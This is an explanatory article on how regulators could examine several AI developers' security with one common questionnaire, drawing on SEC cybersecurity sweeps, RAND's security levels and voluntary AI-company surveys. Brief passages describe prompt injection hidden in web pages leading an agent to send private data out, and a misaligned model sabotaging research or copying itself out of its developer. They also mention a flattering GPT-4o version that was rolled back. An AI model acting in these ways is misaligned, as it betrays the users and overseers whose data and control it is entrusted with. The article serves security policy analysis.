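# Cross-firm examinations of AI developers' security using a common questionnaire

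## What a cross-firm security examination is

A sweep examination covers one subject at many firms in the same period, using the same requests for each. Financial supervisors have worked this way for decades. An outline of the examination programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American securities markets, lists public reports going back to a joint sweep of sales practices in 1996 (SEC 2008). Applied to AI developers, the method means sending every company examined the same set of questions and document requests, called a common questionnaire, to learn how well each one protects its models and the systems around them. The companies that matter most are the few frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety and security, has six members. Its director, Meserole (2026),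 told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that they are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A sweep differs from the SEC's other examinations in what prompts it. A cycle examination happens on a schedule, every two to three years for the riskier investment advisers. A cause examination follows a tip, complaint or press report that suggests a violation. A sweep starts from a risk that many firms may share, and staff examine how a sample of them handles it, so it need not cover a whole industry. US brokers also answer to a self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to FINRA's *Sweep Letters and Updates*, limiting the inquiry to a few carefully chosen firms spares most firms the burden. The SEC still uses sweeps. *Reg S-P Sweep Exams in Effect* (2025), from the compliance consultancy Vigilant, reported that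 some large investment advisers received notice of one within 24 hours of new customer-data rules taking effect that December.

### How it differs from an audit, an investigation, a survey and a scorecard

Several other exercises produce statements about how secure a company is. They differ mainly in whether the company can refuse to answer and whether anyone checks what it says.

| | Who asks | Must firms answer? | Does anyone check the answers? | What becomes public |
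|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep examination | A regulator, or an auditor with access to many firms | Yes, if the law gives the examiner that power | Yes, though more closely at some firms than at others | Sometimes a summary for the whole group |
| Single-firm audit | An outside auditor, usually under contract to the firm | As far as the contract or the law requires | Yes, in depth | Often a summary or redacted report |
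| Enforcement investigation | A regulator that suspects a violation | Yes | Yes, with a view to proving a case | Charges, settlements and penalties |
| Voluntary survey | A researcher, agency or industry body | No | Seldom | Usually combined answers |
| Public scorecard | A researcher or campaign group | No, since it can rest on published material alone | Only against other public material | Grades or comparisons of named firms |

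An audit goes deeper than a sweep. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Developers grant this access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see. They can also influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor publishes. Two such audits may both be sound but impossible to compare, because the auditors asked different questions.

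Sweep examinations are easy to confuse with investigations, partly because the SEC uses the word "sweep" for both. *SEC Enforcement Sweeps* (Aderton and Taustine, 2023) counts five enforcement sweeps in 18 months, which were batches of cases against firms for alleged violations, with at least 65 respondents and more than $1 billion in penalties. A sweep examination can lead to such a case, but most examinations of any kind do not. Of the 1,379 examinations of investment advisers that the SEC completed in fiscal 2007, about 6% led to a referral to its enforcement staff. Even so, a firm that admits a failing in its answers gives evidence to an agency that can punish it, which affects how candid its answers will be.

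A voluntary survey avoids that difficulty, but it relies on firms' unverified reports about themselves, and the firm with the most to hide can decline to take part. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared government-run and voluntary ways of raising security at AI developers. They expected purely voluntary collaboration to improve security only in targeted areas, and only among firms that choose to engage.

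An advantage of scorecards is that anyone can compile one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR compared developers' published safety policies and found that 11 of them covered the security of model weights. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them can run the model.) This is useful to know, but it only shows what companies have promised. A company with a well-written policy and a badly run access system would look the same in the comparison as one that does what its policy says.

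### What comparison adds, and what it costs

A developer might tell an examiner that 200 of its employees can copy its model weights, a figure that is hard to judge on its own. If four similar developers report between 20 and 40, the examiner learns what is normal among such firms and which one to visit. The SEC says one purpose of its sweeps is to compare firms with their peers. The others are to understand the risk more fully, judge how serious it is and recommend regulatory remedies. SEC (2012) lists four goals for its examinations generally, and two of them, informing policy and monitoring risk at firms and across the system, are hard to meet with evidence from a single company.

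Comparison can also show that firms share a weakness. The specialised chips that train and run AI models are a likely source. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest grade of protection, notes that memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor. It adds that commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks. Every developer that uses such chips has the same weakness. An auditor of one developer would record it as that developer's problem, while an examiner who finds it at every firm can raise it with the manufacturer. A fix would still be slow because hardware security features take years to develop.

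Another reason to examine the companies as a group is that a thief needs to steal from only one of them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, states that its protective measures will reduce risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The policy also lets Google accept its security for a model as adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds what others apply to models of similar capability. A company can judge that only from what its competitors publish or choose to share. A cross-firm examination would give at least the examiner the missing facts.

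A common questionnaire examines each firm in less depth, because questions that fit every firm leave out whatever is peculiar to one of them. SEC staff commonly request records from the whole sample but go on site at only a subset, so much of the sample gets only a desk review. An examination of a narrow subject also misses weaknesses outside it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories and warns that strong security against one category leaves a company open to the others. A developer could answer a questionnaire on passwords and access rights perfectly and still be exposed through a poorly secured supplier. Running too many sweeps also appears to have strained the SEC, which in 2006 and 2007 started fewer of them, finished those already under way and gave more attention to routine examinations.

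Comparing a firm with its peers is also unreliable when there are only five or six of them. One unusual firm shifts the average, and all six may be equally weak. An examiner therefore needs a fixed standard based on what the security is for and whom it should stop.

### What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

Model weights usually come first. They are the product of everything that went into training, including computing that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has them needs little more than enough computing power to run the model, and can remove the safeguards the developer trained into it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Weights are very large files that a company can keep on a limited number of servers and monitor,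 which helps the defender.

Training methods and code are harder to contain. Unlike a stolen model, which is a single product, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that such knowledge sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that some of the most valuable ideas could leak in a casual conversation. The experts at the workshop held for the paper worried most about human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people, rather than about hacking. A questionnaire that asked only about servers would miss much of this risk.

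Developers also hold customers' prompts, files and account details. They increasingly have to secure the systems in which AI agents operate as well. Agents are models that carry out tasks by using software and other tools. Meserole divides such a system into the model, the software harness around it, the environment in which it runs and the outside tools it can call. The danger rises when the same agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, because instructions hidden in a web page might make it send the data out.

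The attackers range from lone criminals to intelligence services. Meserole reported that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used AI agents in their operations, and that relatively unskilled criminals have begun to profit from AI-written ransomware. Insiders need less skill, because they start with legitimate access. The developer's own models are the newest threat. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, as a distinct form of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specific to it. A more ordinary problem is that a coding assistant with broad access might show restricted work to an employee who has no right to see it.

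### RAND's five security levels

The closest thing to a common scale comes from a 2024 study by RAND, a US policy research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
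| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with state resources |

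Each level includes the measures of those below it. Protection against insiders starts only at SL3, so a company can fully meet SL2 and still have little defence against a disgruntled researcher. The wording also becomes more tentative at higher levels, from a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers at SL1 to one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them at SL5. Experts agreed much less about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can.

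For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark listing the concrete measures that such a system would need at a minimum. It described these benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google's 2026 framework refers to RAND's levels but adopts only their goals and principles. It recommends a "Security Level 2+", which RAND does not define, for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and level 4 for models that could replace whole research teams. Two developers could both report "level 3" and have quite different controls, so an examiner would do better to ask about the controls and work out the level afterwards.

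Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale with a parallel set of five levels for training methods and know-how. Thiergart and colleagues are working with security staff from frontier developers to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, so that developers have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for SL5 facilities. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 study's lead author, calls for a national effort to reach that level.

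The scale measures attackers by headcount and budget, but Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers steadily more dangerous. A $10,000 operation probably achieves more in 2026 than it did in 2024, so a company that has kept the same controls is probably less secure than it was. RAND also did not design the levels with self-copying models in mind, though Google applies them to that risk as the most useful reference available.

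### The stages of an examination

The order of work below follows SEC practice in outline, with additions for AI developers.

1. The examiner settles the subject, chooses the firms and establishes a power to make them answer. The SEC has that power by statute: it may conduct "reasonable periodic, special, or other examinations" of all the records of brokers and other registered firms. An examiner of AI developers needs an equivalent, or else the firms' consent.
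2. The examiner writes the common questionnaire, wording each request so that the answers will be comparable.
3. Before sending it, the examiner compiles what is already on record about security incidents at the firms and about their shared suppliers, the outside companies with access to several developers' systems or data. SEC examiners likewise go through a firm's filings and other records before they visit.
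4. The firms answer. The most delicate questions concern prior compromises, meaning unauthorised access that happened before the examination, whether or not the firm noticed.
5. Validation follows: the examiner checks answers against documents, interviews, records or technical tests, usually with closer work at some firms than at others.
6. The examiner puts the findings to each firm, which can correct errors of fact, and then reports on the firm and on the group. Most SEC examinations end with a letter that lists deficiencies and asks for a written response. A firm with none receives a short closing letter, which the SEC warns is not a "clean bill of health".

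## How the SEC ran its cybersecurity sweeps of brokers and advisers

The SEC ran two sweep examinations on cybersecurity between 2014 and 2017, and both times it published its sample requests and a summary of its findings. These sweeps are the best-documented precedent for asking many firms the same security questions. Both covered broker-dealers (brokers for short), which trade securities for customers and for themselves, and investment advisers, which manage clients' money or advise on it. The second sweep also covered investment funds.

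In December 2013 the American retailer Target suffered a data breach that began at one of its suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *Five Takeaways About Cybersecurity from the OCIE Cybersecurity Initiative* lists that breach among the reasons cybersecurity was on the SEC's agenda the next year. FINRA began its own sweep of brokers in January 2014, and in March the SEC held a public roundtable with experts from government and industry. On 15 April the SEC's examination office, then called the Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations, announced that it would examine more than 50 firms. Some had received their letters weeks earlier.

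The announcement came with a seven-page appendix of 28 sample requests. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2014) said the office did not often publish such lists. The office was responsible for about 4,500 brokers and more than 10,000 advisers, and nearly all of them would receive no letter in this round. It wanted their compliance staff to be able to use the questions on their own firms. A firm that expected a letter later could also use the list to prepare its answers.

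### What the requests covered

The requests covered how a firm governs cybersecurity, identifies its risks, protects its networks and information, and handles customers' online access and instructions to transfer money. They also covered vendors, detecting unauthorised activity and the firm's own experience of attacks. Many of the requests followed a voluntary cybersecurity framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, had released two months earlier. Morgan Lewis thought the SEC probably wanted to see how widely firms had adopted the framework.

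Several requests needed more than a yes or no because they asked for the dates of particular actions, how often the firm repeated a practice, and the group and job title of whoever was responsible. Morgan Lewis pointed out that only a firm with good records could answer these easily, even though existing rules did not require many of the records. Other requests were open-ended. *BakerHostetler discusses Cybersecurity Concerns for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2014), a law firm memo, mentions one that asked each firm to name its three most serious cybersecurity risks and explain how it had arrived at them.

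The SEC made a broad request for information about past incidents. According to WilmerHale's *SEC To Examine Cybersecurity Preparedness at More Than 50 Registered Broker-dealers*, it asked for a detailed list of security incidents since 1 January 2013, including malware, network break-ins, fraudulent emails in customers' names, extortion attempts and even hardware or software malfunctions. For each incident, the firm had to say whether it had told law enforcement, a regulator or an industry group.

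The 28 requests were only loosely a common questionnaire. Gibson Dunn expected the staff to adapt the list to each firm's systems, and Morgan Lewis warned that some requests might not apply to a given firm. But the staff later published percentages for the whole sample, so they must have asked nearly every firm a core set of the questions.

### The firms and their answers

The staff examined 57 brokers and 49 advisers. Stanganelli calculated in *SEC Cyber-Security Sweep* that this was under 2% of registered brokers and under 1% of registered advisers. The staff used their judgement to choose a cross-section of the industry. Nearly two-thirds of the advisers managed more than $500 million, and most of the advisers' clients were retail investors. Because the selection was not random, the results do not extend reliably to the other 14,000 or so firms. Even in random samples of this size, a result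 of 88% among the brokers would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and 74% among the advisers a margin of about twelve.

The SEC's staff reviewed the same period for all firms of the same type. For brokers, this was calendar year 2013. The staff began examining advisers a few months later and, according to a footnote in the SEC's summary, reviewed their practices from 2013 through April 2014.

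The summary came out on 3 February 2015, less than ten months after the announcement. SecurityWeek's *SEC Examines Response From Financial Advisory, Brokerage Firms to Cyber Threats* and McGuireWoods' *How Does Your Firm Compare?* reported most of the main figures.

| | Brokers | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Has written information security policies | 93% | 83% |
| Audits periodically whether it complies with them | 89% | 57% |
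| Carries out periodic risk assessments | 93% | 79% |
| Requires risk assessments of vendors with access to its network | 84% | 32% |
| Puts security requirements into vendor contracts | 72% | 24% |
| Uses encryption in some form | 98% | 91% |
| Has insurance against cybersecurity incidents | 58% | 21% |
| Has experienced cyber-attacks, directly or through a vendor | 88% | 74% |
| Has received fraudulent emails seeking transfers of client money | 54% | 43% |
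| Has had incidents of misconduct by insiders | 11% | 4% |

The high figures for written policies largely reflect compliance with an SEC rule, Regulation S-P, which already required brokers and advisers to have written policies for protecting customer information. The encryption figures are hard to use because a firm that encrypted only its laptops would count the same as one that encrypted every client record. The two rows on vendors are more informative, and both firms and the SEC could act on them. Four advisers in five had a security policy, but only one in four wrote security into its contracts with the outside companies it relied on.

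Brokers did better than advisers on every protective measure in the table, but the reason was unclear. Brian Rubin, a securities lawyer quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *BDs' Cybersecurity Stronger Than Advisors'* (2015), suggested the firms' size, their business model or the fact that FINRA also oversees brokers, but said one would have to know which firms they were. SEC staff were still looking for links between preparedness and firms' size or complexity. Lawyers at Morrison & Foerster, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster discusses SEC Report on Broker-Dealer and Investment Adviser Cybersecurity* (2015), could not tell from the SEC's summary whether the agency found these rates satisfactory or expected 100%.

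FINRA published the results of its own sweep on the same day, but concentrated on practices that brokers should adopt. Rubin thought FINRA's report was the better guide to building a security programme, while the SEC's figures let a firm compare itself with others. FINRA also found that online and retail brokers were more likely to rank hackers as their top threat, algorithmic trading firms gave more weight to insiders, and large investment banks ranked foreign states and politically motivated hackers higher than other firms did.

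### The limit that the staff stated

The examiners interviewed key employees and read documents. According to Proskauer's *SEC Releases Results of Cybersecurity Examination Sweep*, the staff looked at whether the answers were accurate and how far firms had put their policies into practice, but did not test whether the security programmes were technically sufficient.

The figures are therefore based on more than the firms' own accounts. If a firm said that it reviewed access rights every quarter, an examiner could ask to see the reviews. But the examiner could not learn this way whether an attacker could still get in, for instance through a badly configured server that no policy mentioned.

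### What the 88% can and cannot mean

The share of firms that had experienced cyber-attacks drew much of the attention, and some readers mistook it for the share that had been breached. InvestmentNews' *Brokers do a better job at cybersecurity than investment advisers* (2015) said that most firms had experienced "some kind of data breach". The staff had counted firms that reported cyber-attacks, whether on themselves or through a vendor, and most of the incidents involved malware or fraudulent emails. An email asking a broker to wire a client's money abroad is an attack even if the recipient deletes it, so the 88% could include both a firm that had received one such email and a firm that had had an intruder in its network for months.

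If the 54% of brokers that received fraudulent transfer requests were all among the 88%, about a third of all the brokers were counted for another reason, which could have been a virus on one computer or a serious break-in. Weiss and Johns (2015), two lawyers who summarised the results, noted that the nature and severity of the attacks were unclear.

Financial losses were modest. More than a quarter of the brokers that received fraudulent emails reported losses above $5,000 from them, and none reported a single loss above $75,000. Employee Benefit News' *SEC warns about high threat of cyber attacks* reports that one adviser lost more than $75,000 after its employees didn't follow the firm's procedure for checking identities, and that the client got the money back. A quarter of the brokers with losses also said their employees hadn't followed such procedures. These percentages represent very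 few firms. If 54% of 57 brokers received the emails, that is about 31 firms, of which about eight reported losses above $5,000 and about two of those gave this explanation. Stolen money is also easier to notice than copied data, because the account no longer balances, while copying leaves the original data in place.

Another weakness of the count is that it leaves out attacks firms did not notice. Morgan Lewis cited research from the time which found that intrusions went undetected for more than eight months on average, and that outsiders often discovered them before the firm did. A broker hacked in autumn 2013 might honestly have reported nothing in spring 2014. Undetected attacks also make the two groups hard to compare. Brokers reported attacks more often than advisers, although the review of advisers covered a slightly longer period. Criminals may have preferred brokers, or brokers may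 have detected more attacks because they had stronger controls, in which case a low figure could be a sign of poor monitoring.

The 88% figure shows only that most of these brokers said they had experienced some kind of attack, not how many had lost control of their systems or data. By contrast, the SEC's 2021 request to companies about the SolarWinds compromise concerned a single intrusion.

Of the brokers that said they had received fraudulent emails, 65% had reported them to the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, but only 7% had told law enforcement or another regulator. The SEC had probably not heard of many of these incidents before it asked.

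### The second sweep

In September 2015 the SEC announced another round, again with a sample list of requests. Akin Gump's *SEC OCIE Sharpens Focus on Cybersecurity* (2015) described this round as more targeted than the first. The round covered six topics: how firms govern cybersecurity and assess their risks, how they limit access to their systems, how they stop data from leaking out, how they oversee vendors, how they train staff, and how they respond to incidents. Between September 2015 and June 2016 the staff examined 75 firms, none of them from the first sweep, and generally reviewed the twelve months to the end of September 2015.

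The main change was that the staff did more to validate and test whether firms had implemented their policies and were following them. They published their findings in August 2017 in a report that The Hedge Fund Journal reprinted.

All the brokers, all the funds and nearly all the advisers had written policies for protecting customer information, but the staff found at least one problem at the vast majority of firms. Some policies were too vague to apply, because they gave employees only general guidance or contained no procedure for carrying them out. Other policies were specific enough, but firms did not follow them. For example, some firms required annual reviews of customer protection but did them less often, or required continuous reviews of security measures but did them once a year or never. Some required all employees to take security training but did not check that they had.

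The technical problems were more serious. Some firms ran operating systems that no longer received security fixes from the manufacturer. Some had paid for penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, but did not fix high-risk weaknesses promptly. These firms could truthfully tell an examiner that they tested their defences while those weaknesses remained.

The two sweeps show that even true answers about a firm's policies were a poor guide to how well it was protected. They do not show that firms lied in 2014, since the second sweep examined different firms in a later year and the first had checked its answers to some extent. By 2016 nearly every firm could say that it had a policy, so examiners could no longer use that answer to tell careful firms from careless ones. Firms differed in whether anyone carried out the policy and in what happened after a test found a weakness.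 Much of the evidence for this was in the firms' own training records and test reports, which an examiner could request instead of asking for a description. These findings are a strong argument for checking answers this way from the first round of examinations.

The staff also reported that preparedness had improved since 2014, but this is difficult to verify from the published figures. Hunton's *SEC Risk Alert Highlights Cybersecurity Improvements Suggested Best Practices* presented the improvement as if the same firms had been examined both times, which they had not. The figures on risk assessment are also mixed. In the first sweep, 7% of brokers and 21% of advisers carried out no periodic risk assessments. In the second, 5% of brokers and 26% of advisers and funds carried out none for their critical systems, as The National Law Review's *OCIE Issues Risk Alert Critical Systems Following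 WannaCry Ransomware Attack* reported. The advisers may have got slightly worse, the funds may have made the combined result worse, or the difference may come from the wording of the question or from chance.

The SEC released those last figures in May 2017, ahead of the full report, while the WannaCry ransomware was spreading through unpatched computers around the world, so firms had an urgent reason to read them. The rest of the findings came out more than a year after the last examination ended, and some of the systems they described had presumably changed by then.

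### What carries over to AI developers

Publishing the questions would work as well for AI developers as it did for brokers. Developers outside the examination could use them to check themselves, and independent security specialists could point out gaps before the answers came in. Letting firms prepare does some good if they fix things, and it does less harm when the questions ask for records from a fixed past period, because a company that writes an access policy the week the letter arrives still cannot honestly produce a year of access reviews it never did. The period should be identical for every developer, without the extra months that advisers had in the SEC's sweeps, because a developer's systems and models can change a lot in a few months.

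Examiners of AI developers could also publish a summary, though not in the form the SEC used. The SEC reported percentages of 57 brokers, which made individual firms fairly hard to identify. With six developers, each company accounts for 17 percentage points, and a reader who knows the industry may be able to guess which one lacks a given control.

The SEC could also draw on thousands of regulated firms. It examined a small sample, which left the rest worried that they might be next, and took a fresh sample the following year. By January 2020 its staff were publishing observations based on thousands of examinations, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC publishes observations on industry cybersecurity practices* (2020). An examiner of frontier developers would have to return to the same few companies each time. One advantage is that repeating the same questions would show whether each company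 had improved, which the SEC's two sweeps could not show.

The SEC also didn't have to negotiate for access, because it had statutory power to examine firms. The law firm Proskauer's *Sample SEC OCIE Document Request Letter* opens by citing Section 204 of the Investment Advisers Act. The SEC could also measure firms' answers against a rule it had already enforced. In 2008 it fined a broker $275,000 for inadequate security after hackers had repeatedly broken in over several months. That history gave firms a reason to take the questions seriously. An examiner of AI developers may lack the statutory power, a comparable rule, or both.

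## Earlier questionnaires to AI developers and what they found

No regulator appears to have published a sweep examination of AI developers' security. The nearest case is an inspection by South Korea's privacy regulator, which examined several companies' AI services together and announced its findings in March 2024, but the subject was personal data. Members of the US Congress, including a group of senators in April 2026 and Representative Ro Khanna, have also sent developers letters with questions, but companies are not obliged to reply.

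The rest of the evidence covering several companies comes from voluntary questionnaires and published documents. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies partly on their answers to a survey. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes what AI developers submit under the reporting framework of the G7, a group of rich democracies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety policies of twelve companies.

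| | Questions about security | Who answered | What anyone checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean inspection, 2023–24 | How companies handle personal data, including protection against leaks | Six companies received recommendations | Officials inspected the companies |
| Future of Life Institute survey, 2026 | Emergency response and notifying authorities, but nothing on protecting model weights or on past break-ins | Five of nine companies | Nothing: the institute has to assume that official accounts are true |
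| G7 reporting framework, from 2025 | Security measures and incident management, among other subjects | Three of the same nine companies | The answers are companies' own accounts |
| Stelling and colleagues | None: researchers looked for commitments in published policies | No answers needed | Only the wording of the policies |

### A regulator's inspection of several AI companies

In November 2023, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, working with the country's internet security agency, began the first inspection of generative AI developers on whether people keep control of their own data. Early in the process, The Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Conducts Personal Data Self-Determination Rights Audit for AI Developers* reported on-site inspections of about ten companies, including Naver, Kakao and Google. The commission's recommendations went to a smaller group, which MLex's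 *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024) lists as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two Korean companies, Naver and Wrtn. The four American companies are members of the Frontier Model Forum, so a regulator has already examined most of the leading American developers as a group.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Recommends Improvements to 6 AI Companies*, the commission found that the six companies generally met the basic requirements of Korean privacy law, but that OpenAI, Google and Meta were not doing enough to remove national identity numbers and credit card numbers from their training data. It also found that users could not easily tell that companies employed people to read their conversations and correct the model's answers. Services built on the same model differed in how well they guarded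 against leaks of personal data.

That last finding is the most relevant to security, and the commission could make it only because it had examined several services. It suggests that one product can protect customers' data well and another poorly, even when both use a model from the same developer. The commission recommended that companies set up a process for fixing vulnerabilities promptly. It also decided to give them the addresses of web pages that exposed Koreans' personal information.

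The inspection went further than a survey because officials did not have to rely only on what companies wrote. However, press accounts of the results omit how many companies had each weakness, how the inspectors established this, who could copy model weights, and whether anyone had broken into the companies' systems.

In an earlier case against OpenAI alone, the commission asked the company how it collected and processed data, where its Korean training data came from, and what it had done about legal and ethical concerns. Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI* reports that OpenAI replied in several instalments, but that many of its answers were too general for a thorough assessment. Open-ended requests for a company to describe its practices leave room for such answers.

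The commission has kept examining companies in groups. In June 2024 it recommended that four providers of AI applications, including SK Telecom and the translation company DeepL, make changes (The Asia Business Daily, *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators*). In March 2026 it announced the results of a review of privacy policies in seven sectors (The Asia Business Daily, *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking*, 2026). That review assessed companies' published accounts of how they handle data, so it is closer to a scorecard than to an inspection.

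### What developers have answered voluntarily

For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute emailed a survey to nine companies on 20 April and collected evidence until 3 June. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six domains, using the survey answers and published material. Anthropic came first overall with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

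The questionnaire has 34 questions, most of them multiple choice. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing of models before release, three about models that a company uses internally, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. A company may skip any question. Because the institute publishes all the answers in full, it asks companies to leave out confidential information, which includes most of what a security examiner would want to know. None of the four parts covers past break-ins or the protection of model weights. The institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it.

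The question closest to the subject concerns emergencies. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to tick which of five things they had in place:

- a tested ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested ability to restrict what a model can do, also worldwide
- at least one full live drill in the past 12 months
- a written response plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
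- a 24-hour protocol and contacts for reaching the relevant government agencies

The 2026 survey kept the same list, which fits incidents in which a model misbehaves or people misuse it. Several items would do little after a theft. For example, rolling back a model has no effect on a stolen copy.

In 2025 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI ticked four of the five boxes and xAI ticked two. A year later Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, ticked all five, having added the live drill. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs in both years instead of ticking boxes. It said that it had formal response plans and could roll models back, as it had done with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. It did not say whether it had held a drill in the past year or had a 24-hour protocol with government agencies. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. Nobody checked the ticks, and OpenAI and Anthropic may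 have everything on the list, so Z.ai's higher count does not show that it was ahead of them.

OpenAI also used the final comment box to describe security work that the questionnaire had not covered. It mentioned a policy for receiving reports of security flaws, a bug bounty that pays outsiders for such reports, and grants for security research. It also referred to a longer account of its security measures. The passage on security was nearly the same in both years. All three programmes usefully enlist outsiders to find or fix weaknesses, but they don't show how many employees can access the weights.

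The whistleblowing questions may be useful to a security examiner because an employee who can safely report a weakness is a check on what the company tells outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all answered that their policies bar retaliation against suppliers and vendors with access to company systems, who might notice a problem that the developer's own staff had missed.

Unlike the institute's survey, the G7's reporting framework includes direct questions about security. The G7 launched it in February 2025 as part of its Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to agree on principles for advanced AI. Companies that choose to take part fill in a questionnaire on seven areas, including security measures and incident management. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made substantive submissions. Meta, xAI and Mistral have not, nor have Alibaba Cloud,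 DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are based outside the G7.

Companies answer largely in their own words, which limits comparison. A reader can see which companies took part and which controls each chose to mention. But if one company describes its encryption and another describes its limits on staff access, each may also have the control the other describes. A reader also cannot tell how many people can copy a model unless the company volunteers the number. Because the OECD publishes the submissions in full, a company has good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker.

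### Companies that did not answer

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. xAI, however, had answered fairly frankly in 2025, reporting that it had three full-time technical staff working on AI safety, one more working on product safety, and no written policy on notifying authorities about dangerous models. There is no public explanation of why it stopped, but a company has less reason to answer again once its frank answers are public. Without a second set of answers, nobody can use the survey to see whether xAI has improved.

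Not answering the survey has very little effect on a company's score in the index. Taking part is one of ten indicators in a domain called Information Sharing, which also covers publishing the instructions given to a chatbot and endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute sets no fixed weights, so each expert decides how much an unanswered survey should count. If an expert gave the ten indicators equal weight, taking part would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most about 0.07 points on a scale that goes up to 4.3. The four companies that did not answer received a D or D− in this domain, and Z.ai, which did answer, also received a D.

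A company that stays silent also gives up the chance to supply favourable evidence in the other domains. This is a loss for a company with good unpublished practices, but not for one with something to hide.

### Telling authorities about incidents

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether a company had a "formal, written policy that requires notifying external authorities" when safety testing shows that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if the company will not release it. OpenAI and xAI said they had no such policy, while Zhipu said its policy required it to tell a regulator. OpenAI and Zhipu (Z.ai) repeated their answers in 2026. Google DeepMind replied that it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if a model poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety.

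This question is about dangerous models, so a "no" does not show whether the company would report a break-in. However, OpenAI chose an option that is worded more broadly than the question: "there is no written requirement to notify any external body". The Future of Life Institute repeats that wording in its grading sheet on serious incidents as OpenAI's position on government notification. An expert who read only the sheet could conclude that OpenAI has no written duty to report anything to anyone. An examiner would need to ask separately about dangerous test results, stolen weights and stolen customer data.

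The law may require a company to report an incident even if its own policy does not. According to the institute's summary of two American state laws, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. But under both laws, unauthorised access to model weights counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Copying a model's weights would not by itself trigger the duty, so an examiner will learn little about thefts of weights from reports made under these laws.

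The companies' published commitments vary too. Anthropic has a written procedure for deciding whether an event is reportable, calling in an incident commander, and meeting legal deadlines. Meta says it will update its published report on a model if the model is involved in a major incident. The institute found no commitments from xAI or Mistral to notify governments. For the three Chinese companies, it mostly listed the rules that bind them, which concern unlawful content, so the entries contain almost nothing about what the companies do.

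Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish incident reports, but these cover people misusing the companies' models, not breaking into the companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information on vulnerabilities and on unauthorised access to their models. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, without saying which companies had done so or what had happened. The exchange may well help the companies defend themselves, but it has given outsiders no evidence for comparing their security.

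### Scores based on published policies

Stelling and colleagues scored documents that companies had already published, so they did not need the companies to respond. They assessed twelve safety frameworks, which are company policies on catastrophic risks from AI, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score achieved on each criterion would score 51% overall.

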